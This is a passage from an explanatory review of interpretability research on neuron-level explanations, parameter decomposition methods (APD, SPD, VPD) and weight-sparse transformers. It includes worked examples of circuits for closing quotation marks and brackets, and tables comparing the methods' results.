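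In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested units in a more recent model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of unit activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a unit, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the unit would fire on a passage. This was an easy test, much like the one Friedman and colleagues used, because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, they replaced a unit's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the unit off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units have several unrelated meanings.

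inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many units as the smallest, because it has so many more. A graph with units as its nodes could therefore become harder to read as models grow, even if every node has a clear meaning.

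Part of the disagreement is about whether to describe a unit by what activates it or by what it adds to the residual stream. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the texts that activate a unit into clusters and finds that one unit can have several, such as causes in one cluster and uses of prepositions in another. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead describe what the unit adds, which is always a multiple of the same vector, whatever activated it. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the unit activates did not mention "John".

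Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved a unit's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those units represented something related to the fact.

A clear output makes a unit's connections to later units easier to interpret. Explaining why the unit was active is still difficult, because a mixture of causes can activate it. The connections into a unit are also harder to define than those into a transcoder feature. In many current models, a unit multiplies two weighted sums, so its activation does not split neatly into one part for each contributor.

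Units already work fairly well for practical purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that units can be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Units usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches.

Switching to units would remove the error nodes and the dependence on a transcoder's training, but it would not solve the problems with attention or the limitation that each graph covers one prompt. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. Hindustan Times reports that he also doubts researchers can guarantee a complete picture of what a unit does, since a unit that looks harmless could have a quite different role when it is active together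 with another. An attribution graph records which terms were active together and what each contributed, but only on the prompts that someone has traced.

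## Parameter decomposition and networks trained with few connections

Attribution graphs rely on transcoders, which imitate the original model using a second network, so a graph may describe the imitation more accurately than it describes the original. Two newer approaches work directly on a model's weights. Parameter decomposition splits the weights of a trained network into parts, so that each input needs only a few of the parts. Weight-sparse training holds most of a new network's weights at zero, which leaves few connections to trace.

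### Splitting the weights into parts

A single weight can serve several purposes. For example, a weight of 0.9 might be the sum of 0.6 that helps the network store one fact and 0.3 that helps it store another. Parameter decomposition tries to split all of the network's weights in this way. Each part contains a number for every weight, possibly zero, and the parts add up to the original weights. One part can therefore involve many units and several layers. The intermediate term is then "the network needs part 7 for this input" instead of "unit 2 is above 0.5".

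*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of parameter decomposition, called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD adjusts a set of parts to minimize three quantities called losses.

- The faithfulness loss is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts.
- The minimality loss measures how well a few parts can do the network's work. For each input, the program estimates every part's effect on the output from gradients. It then builds a network from only the k parts with the largest effects and compares its output with the original's.
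- The simplicity loss penalises parts that span many layers or have high rank. A rank-one matrix measures how far its input points in one direction and writes that amount in another direction. A matrix's rank is the number of rank-one matrices needed to build it.

Without the faithfulness loss, the parts could reproduce the outputs with weights unrelated to the network's own. The simplicity loss is needed because a single part could otherwise contain the whole network.

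### Five inputs in two hidden units

Braun and colleagues first tried APD on a small network whose structure researchers already understood. It squeezes five inputs, most of them usually zero, into two hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has two rows and five columns. Each column gives one input's effect on the two hidden units, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. After training, the five columns, plotted as points, often form the corners of a regular pentagon.

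Suppose each column has length 1 and each output has a bias of −0.31. If only x₁ is on, with a value of 1, the sums before the bias are 1 for the first output, 0.31 for its two neighbours on the pentagon and −0.81 for the other two. After the bias and the ReLU, the first output is 0.69 and the rest are 0. Shrinking the other four columns by any amount, even to zero, doesn't change this result. But halving the first column reduces the first sum from 1 to 0.25, because the network uses W twice, and the first output drops to 0.

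This input therefore needs only the first column, and the natural parts of the network are its five columns. Standard matrix factorizations can't find these columns, because they split a matrix with two rows into at most two parts.

APD found all five, though they were about 10% too small. It needed a special adjustment for this network and was very sensitive to its settings. The table compares it with its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). A direction match of 1 means the parts point in exactly the same direction as the columns, and a length ratio of 1 means they are equally long.

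| Network | Direction, APD | Length, APD | Direction, SPD | Length, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden units | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden units | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

### Testing parts by random removal

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) was designed to fix three weaknesses of APD. Each APD part takes as much memory as the whole network, the user has to guess k in advance, and gradients can give a badly wrong estimate of what would happen if a part were removed. SPD replaces the gradients with actual removals.

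1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. For each part, train a very small network to predict its importance g for the current input, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed).
3. Multiply each part by m = g + (1 − g) × r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 keeps its full strength. A part with g = 0 ends up anywhere between absent and full strength.
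4. Run the input through the altered network and compare its output with the original's.

SPD keeps the faithfulness loss and adds three others. Two penalise changes in the output, one when all the layers are altered at once and the other when one layer is altered at a time. The third penalises high importance values, because the program could otherwise avoid both output penalties by rating every part as fully needed.

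The randomness in step 3 lets SPD detect parts that cancel each other out. If one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, completely removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removed all the parts judged unneeded together would miss them. Removing them by different random amounts changes the output, so SPD has to count both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a layer between the two halves of the small network. This layer passes the network's two numbers on unchanged. A transcoder could describe it with any number of features, and the more it used, the narrower the range of inputs each would cover. This problem, called feature splitting, also affected the "during" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

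Parts of the weights can't increase in number this way, because they have to add up to the layer. For example, three parts could each pass on two thirds of the input along one of three directions 120° apart. These parts add up to the original layer exactly. But for an input along the first direction, the first part supplies only two thirds of the output, and the other two together supply the remaining third. Every input needs all three parts, so a split into two is better. SPD found two parts for this layer and also found the five columns. APD failed on this network.

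### A computation that spans layers

A harder test used a network that receives 100 numbers, most of them zero, and has to output x + max(0, x) for each. It has only 50 ReLU units, 25 in each of two layers, so it computes each output using several units across both layers.

APD found parts that, for each input, used much the same units in both layers as the original network. Some parts handled two inputs instead of one, which happened more often than in a version of the network with all 50 units in one layer. APD did not work well on networks with more than two layers.

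SPD split the incoming weights of each layer into 100 parts, one per input. It also succeeded on a network with 102 inputs and 51 units in three layers. The parts closely matched the original computations, although the results depended on the random starting values. Each SPD part belongs to a single weight matrix, so the researchers had to match the parts across layers themselves. That was easy here because each part responded to one known input, but nobody has a list of such inputs for a language model.

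### Parameter decomposition of a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The model is tiny by current standards, but it learned from ordinary text and nobody knew its structure beforehand. Their version of the method, called VPD, draws random strengths for the unneeded parts and adds an adversarial search for the strengths that do the most damage.

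VPD also has a new penalty for parts that are needed on many inputs. Some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the number they read was strongly positive or strongly negative, like the two poles of a unit. The penalty grows slightly faster than the number of uses. A part needed on 1,000 tokens adds about 9,970 to the penalty, while two parts needed on 500 tokens each add a total of about 8,970, so splitting a part with two jobs lowers the total.

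The program could use 38,912 parts but kept only about 10,000 in use. On average, the model needed 205 per token. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the parts rated as needed at all, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. With every part switched on, it did about as well as the original had after 82%. The parts rated as unneeded therefore still contribute a good deal in total, as did the many small weights that MofN dropped.

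The adversarial test gave a mixed result. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the altered model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original's, where 0 means identical. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but argue that a perfect score would be the wrong goal, because an adversary can combine tiny, accidental effects of unused parts that would never add up in practice. They are unsure how much robustness is enough.

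VPD used nearly the same number of parts when given up to eight times as much room for them, whereas transcoders used more features when they had more room. VPD also reproduced the model's predictions with fewer active parts than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues also trained the transcoders on the model's final output. Outside the setting they were trained in, however, those transcoders' errors grew by a factor of 3 to 20, while VPD's stayed about the same.

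### Why one word attends to another

The clearest gain over attribution graphs is in attention, which those graphs treat as fixed. To decide how much a token should take from an earlier one, an attention layer computes a query from the later token and a key from the earlier token. The better the two match, the more information moves. VPD splits the weights for both, so the match score becomes a sum over pairs of parts. Leaving out an adjustment for distance, each pair contributes

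(amount read by the query part) × (match between what the two parts write) × (amount read by the key part)

One query part in the second layer responds to "is" and similar verbs. It matches a key part that responds to "it", so a verb like "is" attends to an earlier "it". This lets the model treat "it is" differently from "he is". This mechanism is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

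These parts usually spread over several attention heads, the units into which designers divide an attention layer. One pair makes tokens attend to nearby earlier tokens in several heads. Removing its query part greatly reduced this attention, while removing any other query part in the layer had little effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced whole predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search for the smallest set of parts that still predicts "her" found six, which form two paths. One path carries the femaleness of "princess" forward through attention, and the other identifies "lost" as a verb that a pronoun may follow. With these six parts alone, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

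The probability falls below 0.0005 when the adversary restores some of the other parts, so the six parts are not the complete explanation they appeared to be. When the search had to find parts that could withstand an adversary, it kept 150, and even then the probability was 0.443 in the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that many published circuits probably look simpler than the computations they describe, because researchers tested them with only one way of removing everything else.

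The small circuits can still suggest hypotheses. The matching circuit for "The prince lost" contains parts that are less specific to one gender. Running the princess sentence through that circuit gave "his", which suggests the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it. A black-box test with neutral nouns could check for this default but couldn't show that the model overrides it through particular weights in the last attention layer.

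They also tried to change the model by hand. Several parts are active almost only after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They changed the output of one of these parts so that the model would complete every emoticon with "o", making a surprised face. This worked, with some side effects. A standard method that trains a small addition to the weights did better when given 947 examples, even though the researchers had picked a task that suited their parts.

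### Is there only one decomposition?

The layer that passes on two numbers can be split into two parts in many ways, since any two perpendicular directions work equally well. The choice doesn't matter here, because inputs generally need both parts, and the parts add up to the same total whichever directions are used, so a reader can treat the two as one larger part.

The two methods' results differed more seriously for the network that computes 100 functions with 50 units. APD split the network's outgoing weights into about 100 parts, one per input. SPD found 50 parts, but nearly every input used them all together, so they are effectively a single part. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because k was poorly chosen, and SPD did reproduce the original computations more closely. But they had been unsure beforehand which result to expect, so the network's correct decomposition was only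 partly known.

For the language model, they repeated VPD from different random starting values and matched each part with its closest counterpart in the other run. A similarity score of 1 would mean the two parts were identical.

| What they compared | Average match between runs |
|---|---|
| VPD, direction a part reads | 0.52 |
| VPD, direction a part writes | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole rank-one part | 0.28 |
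| VPD, whole part before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |

Parts from different runs match far better than chance but much less well than ordinary transcoder features do, so a part named in one run may have no close counterpart in another. Grouping related parts into larger ones raised the match only slightly, to 0.32.

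Bushnaq and colleagues reply that there may be no single correct answer. Networks can do the same job in many equivalent ways, and many decompositions might describe one network equally faithfully. They consider it more important for a decomposition to reflect how the network works than to come out the same on every run. Transcoders, for example, give more consistent results across runs, but they can consistently find features that the model doesn't use.

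The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that the parts are the network's own mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in their XOR networks. It would help to test next whether two runs predict the same effects when someone changes the model. If they do, the differences between their parts matter little.

Splitting a network's weights into a sum of parts may also fail because two computations that share units may have no separate sets of weights that work independently. A ReLU unit's response to one input depends on its other inputs, so removing the weights behind one computation can shift the point at which the unit switches on for another. SPD's success on small networks shows that such a split is sometimes possible, but whether it is generally possible in large models remains open.

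### Training a transformer with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI avoided the problem of splitting shared weights by training models with few nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, from all of them to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. At that rate, a unit with 2,000 possible inputs uses about two of them. González and colleagues had pruned much smaller networks for the same reason before extracting rules from them.

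Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was frozen at its average activation. The nodes of a circuit are units, attention channels (the separate numbers in a query, key or value) and the places where the model reads or writes the residual stream. The edges are nonzero weights.

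### How the model closes a quotation mark

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The published circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges.

1. In the first MLP, unit 985 is positive if a token is an opening bracket followed by either kind of quotation mark. It detects that a quotation has begun.
2. Unit 460 in the same MLP is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
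3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the output of unit 985 as its key. The last token always sends the same positive query, so it attends to the opening mark.
4. The head copies the output of unit 460 from that position.
5. A positive result makes the model write a double mark, and a negative one makes it write a single mark.

For example, suppose the match score is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for nine other tokens. Attention turns scores into shares by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, so the opening mark gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94%. If unit 460 contributes 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, the head passes on about 0.94 or −0.94, respectively.

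These steps are intermediate rules of the kind DeepRED was meant to find, with one term for where the quotation began and another for which mark opened it. A black-box method could reveal that the closing mark matches the opening one, but not that the model stores the opening mark's position and type in separate units. Together, the two units and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could check all of them. Some nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code, so their labels are reliable only for this task.

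### A circuit that predicted a mistake

Another task is to close a list with one square bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A later attention head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. But two opening brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is lower than the value for the short flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did, even with nothing removed from it. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Gao and colleagues also put extra opening brackets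 in a comment, which made the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets instead of one.

Someone testing the model as a black box might have found this weakness by chance when trying long lists, but examining the circuit showed where to look and why the model fails. Correctly predicting new behaviour in the full model is also stronger evidence than showing that a pruned circuit still works.

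This circuit is less tidy than the first. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues interpreted the circuits for only three tasks by hand. They chose those tasks because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

### Size and cost

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing the few nodes in a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

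Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable dense ones.

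Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together, with small "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. These results suggest that the two models store similar information, but not that they process it in the same way.

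### Explaining a model or training a simpler one

Bushnaq and colleagues studied a closely related task in their dense model, predicting the closing angle bracket after "< u , v". Their circuit has 158 parts, compared with 12 nodes for closing a quotation mark in the sparse model. Without the adversarial test, their circuit shrinks to 14 parts.

The tasks, models and types of node differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. But they suggest that some of the sparse circuit's simplicity could come from an easier test. Gao and colleagues froze the rest of the network in only one way, which they acknowledge is an imperfect check. An adversarial test might show that the quotation circuit also depends on nodes they left out. However, the circuit's connections are the model's actual weights, and there are few enough to inspect directly.

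The sparse approach also makes uniqueness less of a problem, because training determines which connections exist and nobody has to choose how to divide the weights. It is still unclear whether an ordinary model would use the same method as the sparse one, but both make the same mistake with long lists, which is some evidence that it might.

The later paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether people can explain single weights without first choosing a task. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models passed its checks, far more than in dense models. A single weight can still contribute differently to many circuits. The paper presents sparse models as useful for developing such methods until researchers find an equally readable way to divide the weights of dense models, which is the goal of parameter decomposition.
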